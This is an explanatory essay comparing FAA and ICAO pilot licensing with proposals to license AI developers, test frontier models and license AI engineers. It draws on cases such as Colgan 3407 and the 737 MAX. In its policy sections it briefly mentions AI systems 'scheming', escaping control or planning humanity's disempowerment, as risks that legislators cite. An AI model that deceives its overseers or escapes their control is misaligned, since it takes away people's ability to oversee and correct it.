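# Pilot Licensing as a Model for Licensing AI Developers and Operators

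## What must a pilot show to be allowed to fly?

A pilot licence is a state's permission for a named person to fly an aircraft, within stated limits. People who want governments to control powerful AI often point to aviation, but few authors have used the pilot licence as a template for licensing the people or firms that build or run such systems. Most proposals that invoke aviation would license companies or approve models, which is closer to how regulators treat airlines and aircraft designs.

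### The international minimum

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the minimum standards for every country's licensing rules. Its Council adopted the first licensing standards on 14 April 1948, as an annex to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The basic rule in the current edition, ICAO's *Annex 1, Personnel Licensing* (2022), is that nobody may act as a flight crew member without a valid licence appropriate to their duties. The same rule covers people who fly remotely piloted aircraft from the ground. Under an amendment that the Council adopted in March 2024, approved training for these remote crews must take place, from 26 November 2026, in a training organisation that a state has approved and supervises. The older text of this training rule covers only crews on board and air traffic controllers.

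Annex 1 consists of standards, worded with "shall", and recommended practices, worded with "should". States undertake to conform to the standards, but ICAO cannot force them to. Article 38 of the treaty requires a state whose rules differ from a standard to tell ICAO, which publishes the differences. States also publish their own lists, such as Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026).

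States conform to the Annex 1 standards mostly so that other states will recognise their licences. ICAO issues no licences itself; each state issues them under its own law. The treaty obliges other states to recognise a licence if it meets the Annex 1 standards and the pilot uses it on an aircraft registered in the state that issued or validated it. A licence below the standards is valid only in the issuing state's airspace, unless another state allows the holder to fly in its airspace.

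A Canadian pilot can fly a Canadian-registered aircraft to Brazil on her Canadian licence. To fly a Brazilian-registered aircraft, she needs Brazil to validate or convert that licence. A validation depends on her Canadian licence and ends if Canada suspends or revokes it. A conversion gives her a new Brazilian licence, which stays valid even if the Canadian one lapses. Brazil sets the conditions in either case and may ask for more training or new exams, particularly if she wants to fly professionally. Since 2017, according to ICAO's *Amendments and Manuals*, states with common licensing regulations can agree to validate one another's licences automatically.

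### From first solo to airline captain

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots, and the licence is officially called a pilot certificate. The rules are in eCFR's *Part 61—Certification*, part of the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations. The six grades of pilot certificate are student, sport, recreational, private, commercial and airline transport. Someone who sets out at sixteen to become an airline captain will need four of them.

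A student pilot must be at least 16 to fly a powered aircraft alone. She does not have to pass a government exam or log a minimum number of hours before her first solo. Her instructor gives her a written test on the rules and on the aircraft she will use, judges when she is ready, and signs her logbook. She needs a medical certificate and stays under the instructor's authority. She may not carry passengers, so she is the only person in the aircraft she can hurt. ICAO also tells states to write their student rules so that students do not become a hazard to other traffic.

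A student pilot can apply for a private licence at seventeen. eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* requires at least 40 hours of flight time, including at least 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. Within that total, she needs three hours of training at night, with ten take-offs and ten landings, three hours of flying by instruments alone, and three hours of cross-country training. One of her solo flights must cover 150 nautical miles, with landings at three places. She must also spend at least three hours preparing with an instructor in the two calendar months before the practical test, so she cannot complete her hours, stop for a year and then take the test without further training. A simulator can ordinarily replace only two and a half hours of the training.

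She then takes two tests. The knowledge test is multiple-choice, usually taken on a computer, and covers subjects such as air law, weather, navigation, aircraft performance and human error. The pass mark is 70 per cent. The practical test is an oral examination followed by a flight with an examiner, who is usually an experienced private citizen authorised by the FAA to test applicants. The examiner follows a published standard and has her recover from a stall, divert to another airport and deal with a simulated engine failure. An applicant who meets the requirements is entitled to the certificate. The FAA may refuse people who are neither citizens nor resident aliens, but it has no general power to turn away qualified applicants to limit the number of pilots.

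The medical certificate is a separate document. An FAA-designated doctor examines the applicant under Part 67 of the regulations, which covers eyesight, hearing, the heart, mental health and neurological conditions. A private pilot needs at least a third-class certificate, which lasts 60 months, or 24 months from age 40. A history of epilepsy or psychosis disqualifies an applicant in every class, although the FAA can make individual exceptions. Many private pilots of smaller aircraft may instead fly on a driving licence, under a lighter scheme with its own medical checks and limits.

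A pilot with a private licence may carry friends but may not fly for pay. To fly in cloud or poor visibility, she must add an instrument rating, which requires its own training, knowledge test and practical test.

The commercial licence is the first that lets her earn money as a pilot. She must be 18 and already hold a private licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 61.129 Aeronautical experience* (2025) sets the minimum at 250 hours, including 100 as pilot in command (the person responsible for the flight) and 20 of further training. ICAO's international minimum is lower, at 200 hours, or 150 on an approved course. Under eCFR's *§ 61.125 Aeronautical knowledge*, she can learn the theory from an instructor or a home-study course. She must then pass a second knowledge test and a second practical test, which has tighter flying tolerances than the first. To use the licence, she needs a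 second-class medical certificate, which lasts 12 months and requires 20/20 distant vision in each eye, with glasses if necessary. The third class requires only 20/40.

With this licence she can tow banners, survey pipelines or, if she also has an instructor certificate, teach. Many American pilots teach to build up the hours they need for the next licence. For the full airline transport licence she must be 23 and have 1,500 hours, including 500 of cross-country flying, 100 at night, 75 on instruments and 250 as pilot in command. Graduates of approved aviation degrees and former military pilots can get a restricted version with fewer hours. Before the knowledge test for multi-engine aeroplanes she must take a course with 30 hours of classroom work and 10 in simulators. After passing the practical test she may captain an airliner, provided she holds a first-class medical certificate, which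 lasts a year, or six months from the age of 40. US airline co-pilots also need an airline transport licence. Congress ordered this requirement after a fatal crash in 2009, and its benefit is still disputed.

### Which aircraft she may fly

None of these grades entitles her to fly every aircraft. Her licence also carries ratings, which are entries that add to or limit what she may do. A class rating such as "single-engine land" covers many small aeroplanes that handle similarly. Bigger and faster aircraft differ too much to share a class rating, so she needs a type rating, which covers one basic design and the variants that handle alike.

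The FAA requires a type rating for large aircraft (those over 12,500 pounds at take-off), jets, powered-lift aircraft, which rise vertically and then cruise on wings, and any other aircraft for which it specifies one when approving the design. ICAO requires a type rating for aircraft that need at least two pilots and for most helicopters. For a two-pilot aircraft, the applicant must gain supervised experience in the type or in a simulator, practising normal flight, engine and system failures, instrument approaches, recovery from extreme attitudes, and what to do if the other pilot collapses. She must then demonstrate her skill in that type and show theoretical knowledge at airline transport level. A state can also issue a partial type rating, such as one that lets its holder command the aircraft only during cruise.

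A regulator can add requirements for a single model without creating a type rating. In the US, an ordinary helicopter rating would otherwise cover the Robinson R-22, a light two-seat helicopter, but Part 61 begins with a special regulation for the R-22 and the larger R-44. To command an R-22, a pilot needs either 200 hours in helicopters, including 50 in the R-22, or 10 hours of training in the R-22 and an instructor's endorsement. Pilots who qualify by the shorter route must pass a further review in the R-22 to continue commanding it beyond twelve months. Much of the training covers low rotor speed and mast bumping, in which the rotor hub strikes the shaft that carries it.

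### Keeping the licence and losing it

The FAA issues pilot certificates without an expiry date. A certificate stays valid unless its holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it, but the right to use it can lapse. ICAO requires each state to ensure that licence holders stay competent and have flown recently, and lets the state decide what counts as recent.

In the US, a pilot in command must have had a flight review within the past 24 calendar months. The review includes at least an hour of ground instruction and an hour in the air with an instructor. A pilot cannot formally fail it, but an instructor who is not satisfied withholds the endorsement, and the pilot trains further and tries again. To carry passengers, she must also have made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days in the same category and class of aircraft, and in the same type where a type rating applies.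 Carrying passengers at night requires three take-offs and three landings at night. To fly on instruments, she must have made six instrument approaches in the past six months and practised holding patterns and tracking a course. Captains of jets and of aircraft that need two pilots take a yearly proficiency check, and airlines run further checks, largely in simulators.

Between checks, much depends on the pilot's honesty. Pilots must stop flying when they know their health has declined in a way that could make them unsafe, and in private flying nobody inspects the logbook before each flight.

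Federal law also lets the FAA re-examine any certificate holder at any time, and in practice it does so when an accident or incident gives it reason to doubt someone's competence. A pilot who fails or refuses the re-examination can lose the certificate. The FAA can also suspend or revoke a certificate for breaking the operating rules, a drug conviction, flying after drinking, refusing an alcohol test, or a second drink-driving penalty within three years. Pilots must report each drink-driving penalty to the FAA within 60 days, and they can lose the certificate for failing to report one. After a revocation, the former holder ordinarily has to wait a year before applying for any new certificate.

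The pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an agency independent of the FAA that also investigates accidents. An administrative law judge hears the evidence, the Board can review the judge's decision, and a federal court can review the Board's. The Board does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. An appeal normally suspends the penalty until the Board decides. If the FAA declares an emergency, however, the pilot cannot fly during the appeal, and the Board must decide the case within 60 days.

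### Carrying strangers

Each higher licence requires more experience and stricter medical exams. It also allows the pilot to put more people at risk, and those people know less about the pilot. A 2015 court case concerned exactly when a private licence is no longer enough.

Judge Pillard's opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, *Flytenow, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2015), concerned Flytenow's website, where private pilots posted planned flights so that "enthusiasts" could come along and pay part of the cost. Private pilots may not take compensation, with seven narrow exceptions. One lets passengers share the cost of fuel, oil, airport charges and aircraft rental, as long as the pilot pays at least an equal share and everyone on board has a genuine common purpose for the trip. Flytenow asked the FAA whether its service qualified, and the FAA replied that pilots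 who used it would be common carriers, like airlines.

Under the FAA's definition, a common carrier (1) holds itself out as willing to (2) transport people or property (3) from place to place (4) for compensation. Flytenow disputed the first and last elements. It argued that cost-sharing within the exception was not compensation, but the court held that it was still compensation, even though the exception permits it. Flytenow also argued that its pilots did not hold themselves out to the public, since only members could see the flights and a pilot could turn down anyone for any reason. But anyone could join by filling in an online form. The court upheld the FAA on both points, and ABA Journal's *Uber-type flight app shuts down after DC Circuit decision* reported that Flytenow closed as a result.

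A private pilot may e-mail her friends about a spare seat, and in some circumstances may pin a note to a bulletin board, but she may not offer the seat to the public at large, even if the aeroplane and the money involved are the same. The court reasoned that "unsuspecting passengers" might take such a pilot for someone with a commercial pilot's experience and credentials. Friends have at least some idea of whom they are flying with. This is a justification for the rule, not evidence that it prevents accidents. Pillard gave it in answer to a claim of unequal treatment, where the FAA needed only a conceivable rational basis for its distinction.

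Common carriage requires an air carrier certificate as well as a commercial licence, so the Flytenow pilots would have needed both. The certificate authorises a business, even if that business is one person with one aeroplane.

### People, designs and companies

An ordinary airline flight therefore requires several permissions, which regulators grant and withdraw separately. Pilots rated to fly the Boeing 737 MAX kept their licences when the FAA grounded the aircraft in 2019, and an airline keeps flying with other captains after the FAA revokes one captain's licence. The permissions still affect one another. When the regulator approves an aircraft's design, it also sets how many pilots the aircraft needs, which helps determine who must hold a type rating.

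ICAO sets standards for the personal licences of pilots, maintenance engineers and mechanics, air traffic controllers, flight dispatchers, and the radio operators who talk to aircraft over the oceans. It has no licence for the engineers who design aircraft. Regulators check those engineers' work by examining the design.

| Permission | Who or what it covers | What the regulator examines |
|---|---|---|
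| Pilot licence (US: pilot certificate) | A named person | Knowledge, flying skill, experience and health |
| Type certificate | An aircraft design | Whether the design meets airworthiness standards |
| Air operator certificate (US: air carrier certificate) | A company that carries passengers or cargo commercially | Management, procedures, crew training and maintenance |

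## Does licensing pilots make flying safer?

Nobody has measured the effect of pilot licensing as a whole. Almost every country requires licences, so researchers have no comparable group of unlicensed pilots to study. The nearest American case is the ultralight, a one-seat aircraft weighing less than 254 pounds that anyone may fly without a licence. But the FAA does not require owners to register ultralights, and there is no reliable accident rate for them. Researchers have instead had to study changes to individual requirements. Since 2010, for example, Congress has raised the number of flying hours airline co-pilots need and relaxed the medical rules for private pilots.

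### Airlines and private flying

US accident statistics separate the airlines from general aviation. The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* define general aviation as all civil flying not done by airlines, commuter carriers or on-demand charter operators. It includes most private flying, as well as flight lessons and crop-dusting.

General aviation had 1,097 accidents in 2023, 186 of them fatal, or 3.86 accidents and 0.65 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours (General Aviation News, 2025). The major airlines had no fatal accidents that year or in eight of the previous twelve, according to a chart of official figures by Voronoi, a data-graphics site. In 2024, accidents involving US civil aircraft killed 321 people, none of them on a scheduled US airline, according to Aero Corner's *Most Plane Crash Deaths in America Don't Happen on Airlines*. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter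 collided near Washington, killing 67 people in the deadliest US airline accident since 2001. GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2025* (2025), a newsletter from a joint government and industry committee, estimated that general aviation had 0.60 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in the fiscal year to mid-August.

Airline pilots hold the highest grade of licence, but they also have a second pilot, better-equipped aircraft, company procedures, professional mechanics and dispatchers who help plan the flight. They mostly use large airports with air traffic controllers. After an accident, investigators recommend changes that regulators can impose on every airline. Airbus's *Fatal Accidents* calls the technology in each new generation of aircraft a key reason for the long fall in accident rates, though Airbus has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells aircraft.

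*Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots*, an FAA study (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021), notes that pilots with first- and second-class medical certificates report many hours of commercial flying but have most of their accidents on personal flights. This helps to separate the pilot's effect on safety from that of the operation, because these pilots hold the same licence on personal flights but lack the airline's aircraft, procedures and second pilot.

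### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York. Its pilots let the speed fall until they set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of an impending stall. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose. The captain instead pulled back on the controls, which stalled the wing, and then pulled against a second device that was pushing the nose down. The aircraft hit a house about 27 seconds after the first warning, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

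The captain had 3,379 flight hours and an airline transport licence. The first officer, or co-pilot, had 2,244 hours and a commercial licence. When Colgan hired them, he had 618 hours and she had 1,470. NTSB investigators found that the captain had failed four FAA flight tests between 1991 and 2007, though he passed each on his second attempt within six weeks. Three of the failures came before he applied to Colgan, and he had told the airline about only one of them. The first officer had built up her hours around Phoenix, Arizona, and minutes before the crash she told the captain that she had never seen icing conditions before she joined Colgan.

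Both pilots in the Colgan crash were properly qualified under federal rules, according to the first finding in NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022). Investigators also concluded that the captain had never built a good foundation in flying by instruments, and that nobody had identified and dealt with his weaknesses. Ice had little effect on the aircraft, but fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, and Colgan's stall training had not fully prepared them for an unexpected stall.

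The victims' families campaigned for stricter rules. Regional airlines had suffered the last six fatal US airline accidents, and pilot performance was a possible factor in four of them, according to *Initial Pilot Training* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In August 2010 Congress required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport licence, with at least 1,500 flight hours, by August 2013. Until then, first officers had needed only a commercial licence, which required 250 hours.

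Congress let the FAA credit academic training towards the 1,500 flight hours if the training would improve safety more than the hours it replaced. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) therefore lets military pilots and aviation graduates become first officers at 21 with the restricted licence. Military pilots need 750 hours, graduates of approved four-year courses need 1,000, and graduates of approved two-year courses need 1,250.

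The rule would have kept the captain out of an airline cockpit in 2005 and delayed the first officer by 30 flight hours. Both pilots had far more than 1,500 hours by the night of the crash.

Defenders of the 1,500-hour rule point to the fall in airline deaths since the 2010 law that introduced it. In *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, Perkinson (2026) concludes that the rule saved lives, citing nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the law and a 99.8 per cent fall in the fatality rate between 2010 and 2024. Perkinson writes for the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that campaigned for the law. But airlines did not have to comply with the rule until August 2013, and they had no fatal accidents in 2011 or 2012. The law also brought stricter limits on duty hours, better record-keeping and more training in recovering from stalls. Some of the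 earlier disasters had nothing to do with the pilots' experience. In 1996, for example, a fuel tank explosion on TWA Flight 800 killed 230 people.

Regional airlines, which hire most new airline pilots, have pressed for shorter routes to qualifying. In 2022 Republic Airways asked to hire graduates of its own academy with 750 flight hours. The FAA refused because it did not find the proposal equally safe, according to *Duckworth Announces Opposition to Bryan Bedford's Nomination to be FAA Administrator*, from Senator Duckworth's office. Bryan Bedford, Republic's chief executive at the time, now runs the FAA. *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that he declined to commit to the rule at his confirmation hearing in June 2025. By December he was telling senators that he supported the rule alongside structured training, according to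 Perkinson.

Congress has ordered a new airline-style training programme for pilots seeking the restricted licence. The FAA was due to issue the requirements by November 2024 but still had no date for doing so in February 2026, according to GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026).

### The Pilot Source Studies

The most direct evidence on flight hours comes from the Pilot Source Studies of 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2018. A group of mostly university aviation researchers collected regional airlines' hiring and training records. They compared new pilots by background and flight hours, looking at how many completed the training and how much extra training they needed.

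The first round covered 2,156 pilots whom six airlines hired between 2005 and 2009, before the law. Those with 500 to 1,000 flight hours did best. In the second round, which covered 4,024 pilots at seven other airlines, those with 1,001 to 1,500 hours did best. Flight instructors and graduates of aviation degrees did well in both rounds.

For the third round, *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016) used records of 6,734 pilots to see how the new rule had worked. It found that pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer needed less extra training, both in their first supervised airline flights and in later refresher courses. So did recent graduates and pilots who had already worked for an airline. Recent graduates again did better in the 2018 round, according to *Mind the Gap*, a paper from the Regional Airline Association (RAA). The RAA argues that skills fade while pilots spend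 about 18 months flying small single-engine aircraft in clear weather to reach the minimum hours.

None of these studies measured accidents, and a pilot who needs two extra simulator sessions may be as safe afterwards as one who needed none. The researchers could also study only pilots whom regional airlines had hired, and those who joined with several thousand hours may have changed career late or been out of training for years. In the later results, it is hard to separate the effect of having few hours from the effect of structured training, because the law requires new first officers with fewer than 1,500 hours to have come from the military or an approved degree course. Several of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots.

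The studies are still a problem for the rule's defenders. If flight hours alone prepared people for airline work, the pilots with the most hours should have found the training easiest, but they didn't.

Both sides also have money at stake, because a higher minimum makes new pilots scarcer, which tends to raise wages and airlines' costs. According to GAO, first-year pay for regional first officers rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, though airlines were also competing for pilots after the pandemic.

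### Flying without the FAA's medical certificate

Congress ordered the lighter medical scheme for private pilots, called BasicMed, which began in May 2017. A pilot who has held an FAA medical certificate at some point since July 2006 can be examined by an ordinary doctor and take an online course instead of renewing it. Nearly 80,000 pilots had qualified by early 2023, according to General Aviation News' *New report validates BasicMed* (2023). The scheme first covered aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds with up to five passengers. Congress has since extended it, and FAA's *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* (2024) raised the limits to 12,500 pounds and six passengers.

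Mills and Greenhaw compared 28,904 BasicMed pilots with 95,305 holders of third-class medical certificates over BasicMed's first 32 months. The BasicMed pilots had 7.3 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 1.6 of them fatal, and the certificate holders had 7.0, 1.4 of them fatal. Neither difference was statistically significant. The hours are estimates based on what pilots had reported at their medical exams, so these rates are not comparable with those for general aviation as a whole.

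The BasicMed pilots were about ten years older, with a median age of 67. After adjusting for age, flying time and other differences, their estimated odds of an accident were 9 per cent higher, with a range from 9 per cent lower to 30 per cent higher. For fatal accidents the range was from 28 per cent lower to 55 per cent higher, so the study could have missed a substantial increase. All the pilots had passed an FAA medical fairly recently. Among the BasicMed pilots who had accidents, the median time since their last medical was 2.9 years. The study therefore tested what happens when FAA medicals lapse for a few years, and could not show what would happen if nobody had ever had one.

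A second FAA study covered deaths from all causes, on the ground as well as in the air. Norris, Skaggs and Chidester (2022), in *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots*, followed 29,248 pilots in each group. After adjusting for age and past medical waivers, they found BasicMed pilots had a 53 per cent higher risk of dying from a medical cause than third-class pilots. Their risk of dying from something that incapacitates suddenly was three times as high.

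The two results are compatible, because illness causes few accidents in small aircraft. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) counted accidents and lesser incidents from 2017 to 2019 in *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*. BasicMed pilots had two events with medical causes and 212 caused by human factors, a category that covers mistakes in flying and judgement. For third-class certificate holders, the counts were 15 and 2,128. With so few medical cases, even a threefold difference in pilots' risk of collapse would barely change the total.

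### What a type rating could not fix on the 737 MAX

A regulator can test pilots only on what it knows about the aircraft. Boeing designed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, so that pilots who already held the 737 type rating could fly it. The FAA agreed that pilots moving from the previous model needed only a short computer course and no simulator training. Simulator time is expensive, and US House investigators found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

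The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which could move the tail surface to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing did not explain MCAS in the pilots' manual or the conversion course. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. A jury acquitted one of the two, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

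In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots that they could stop these movements by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail surface. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so in March 2019, when another false reading triggered MCAS. But they had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual backup wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

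Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The US grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA made Boeing change the software so that it compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time it is triggered, and leaves pilots enough control to overpower it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again, but their type rating stayed the same. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about such systems.

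### Which parts of a licence do the work

The FAA estimated the value of each part of its 2013 rule for airline pilots separately. Requiring first officers to hold an airline transport licence would cost about $6.4 billion, or $4.1 billion after savings from the reduced-hour routes, and FAA economists could not identify any accidents that this would prevent. The rule also created the classroom and simulator course for new airline pilots and required first officers to have a type rating. The economists expected those parts to bring $577 million in safety benefits at a cost of $313 million. These were forecasts, and extra hours may help in ways that are hard to trace to a particular accident. But the forecasts fit the Pilot Source results and the case of the Colgan first officer, who had learned nothing about ice from her hours in Arizona.

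Passing a test is weak evidence of skill if the examiner sees only the final attempt. The Colgan captain eventually passed all his tests, but his record of failures was a better guide to his flying than his licence. The Pilot Source Study found that new hires with fewer failed FAA tests did better in airline training. Airlines must now check pilots' records in an FAA database before hiring them.

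Routine medical checks are hardest to justify for private pilots who have already passed one. BasicMed provides no evidence about airline pilots, because it does not cover them.

The case for recurrent training is the strongest, though most of the evidence comes from accident investigations. Recurrent training gives airlines repeated chances to notice a struggling pilot, and lets pilots practise emergencies that may never arise in thousands of ordinary hours. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and monitor the flight more closely, and to provide remedial training. The crew of Flight 3407 had failed to do either, though the captain and first officer each had a valid licence and more than 2,000 flight hours.

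## Whom would the proposed AI licences cover, and what would they require?

Most proposals to license AI would have a regulator examine a company or a model. The most detailed plan for licensing people covers the engineers who build AI systems, although aviation has no licence for the engineers who design aircraft. Few people have proposed examining the people who direct AI systems in use, who are the closest equivalent of pilots.

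### Licensing companies

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, announced a framework for a licensing law.

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a short outline reproduced in AGORA, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A small firm could therefore need a licence even for a modest model if the model is meant for a high-risk use.

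To get the licence, a company would have to register information about its models and run programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general also enforce the rules. The body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents, and report on AI's effects on the economy, including jobs. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, intended to make it harder for the industry to capture the body.

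A licensed company could still face lawsuits. Under the framework, both the oversight body and private citizens could act against AI companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm that the law recognises. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

The licence conditions resemble those for an air operator certificate, which airlines need because they carry passengers. But the framework would license model developers, which are more like Boeing than an airline. Deployers would not need a licence, though in high-risk settings they would have to tell people when AI is making decisions about them and offer a human review. The framework sets no qualifications for anyone's staff and leaves open whether a company would need its licence before training a model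 or only before releasing it.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. The licensing regime never became law. In 2025 he and Hawley introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal testing programme. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations), according to a summary by Congress Docket. The senators are concerned about incidents such as loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming" by an AI system.

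The senators had earlier proposed licensing companies, but this bill calls for testing models instead. Within 360 days of its becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, based on the test results, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The programme would also develop options for government control, potentially including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

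### Approving models

In 2023, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared AI licensing to both a driver's licence and the certification of a Boeing aircraft. These comparisons suggest different systems, because a driving examiner tests a person, who may then drive many kinds of car, while certification covers only the aircraft's design.

Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), took up the aircraft comparison. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and wants AI regulation to follow agencies like the FAA. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party in four areas:

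- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three risks

The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, much as the FAA authorises private examiners to test pilots.

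Anthropic previously campaigned for transparency laws. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI could threaten the security of banks and critical infrastructure. He adds that the most powerful systems may eventually need stricter controls if they come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

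Amodei's proposal is essentially a type certificate for AI models, with a power to ground them like the one the FAA used on the 737 MAX. He justifies it by comparing AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people "if designed or operated poorly". In aviation, pilot licences and air operator certificates deal with the risk of poor operation. His proposal would require developers, as companies, to protect their models from theft, test their own defences and report incidents promptly. It has no requirements for the people who direct AI systems in use.

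### Licensing engineers and users

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, set out the plan to license engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict how the disease would progress. A review cited in the article examined 62 such models and found none fit for clinical use.

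Sharma models the proposal mainly on medical licensing. American states license doctors, but Sharma wants a single federal board for AI engineers because the technology crosses state borders. A footnote lists federal licences for pilots, investment advisers and nuclear reactor operators as precedents. It also cites the Flytenow case, but wrongly describes the company, which ran a website for sharing real flights, as a developer of flight simulation software.

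The board would first have to decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, and configuring one probably would, but Sharma leaves open whether to include compiling the training data or testing the finished model. The board could later create tiers of licence, the closest thing in the plan to a pilot's grades and ratings. It could also let unlicensed engineers do simpler work, much as nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors once did.

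Applicants would have to complete standardised training and demonstrate competence. Sharma wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses in safety, security or ethics, which very few now do, but proposes no equivalent of the FAA's 40 flight hours or 70 per cent pass mark. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's example is the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, one edition of which took thousands of experts six years to produce. AI engineering may not have enough settled knowledge for an examiner to test, which would be a problem for any such licence.

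Engineers who broke the standards could face a fine, retraining, a restriction to certain kinds of work, or the suspension or loss of their licence. Because medical boards are often slow to discipline their own profession, Sharma suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. The board could have equal numbers of practising engineers and members from outside the profession.

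The licence would also change how courts treat engineers. A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry's usual practice is careless, but in a malpractice case it must largely defer to expert witnesses on what competent members of the profession do. American courts have refused to treat programmers as professionals in this sense, partly because programmers are not licensed. Sharma expects the malpractice standard to protect careful engineers when a system fails, including those who follow a respectable minority view. It would also give them grounds to refuse an order to cut corners, since an employer cannot require malpractice.

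Large teams build AI systems, so someone has to decide who is responsible when one fails. Sharma would hold the engineer who gave final approval to a product responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the safety tests. The precedent comes from civil engineering. After walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, killing 114 people, a professional committee found that the engineer who approved the final design with a seal was responsible for the whole design. The AI engineer's role would be somewhat like that of a pilot in command, but it would cover months of colleagues' work rather than one flight.

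Sharma would require a licence only for engineers who offer their expertise to the public, not for academic researchers or open-source contributors. By comparison, a scientist studying a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The FAA makes a similar distinction when it asks whether a pilot is offering flights to the public. This distinction is harder to apply to AI, because anyone can download an open-source model and use it. An experimental model can also do damage before its developer sells it, for instance if it escapes control or somebody steals it.

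Others have proposed an "AI driver's licence" for people who use AI systems. Of all these proposals, its coverage is the most like a pilot licence's, since the holder would operate a machine that someone else designed. If it applied to everyone who uses a chatbot, it would cover far more people than any aviation licence.

### US policy in late 2026

The US government does not require a licence to develop or release a frontier model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims mandatory licensing, though it provides for "trusted partners" with early access to models. That status may be valuable, but it is a privilege for selected organisations, not a legal requirement like an airline pilot's licence. Amodei welcomed the order as a step towards a greater role for government.

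In September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Unlike airlines, these companies have no certificate to lose if they fail an audit.

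A bill now before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further and ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

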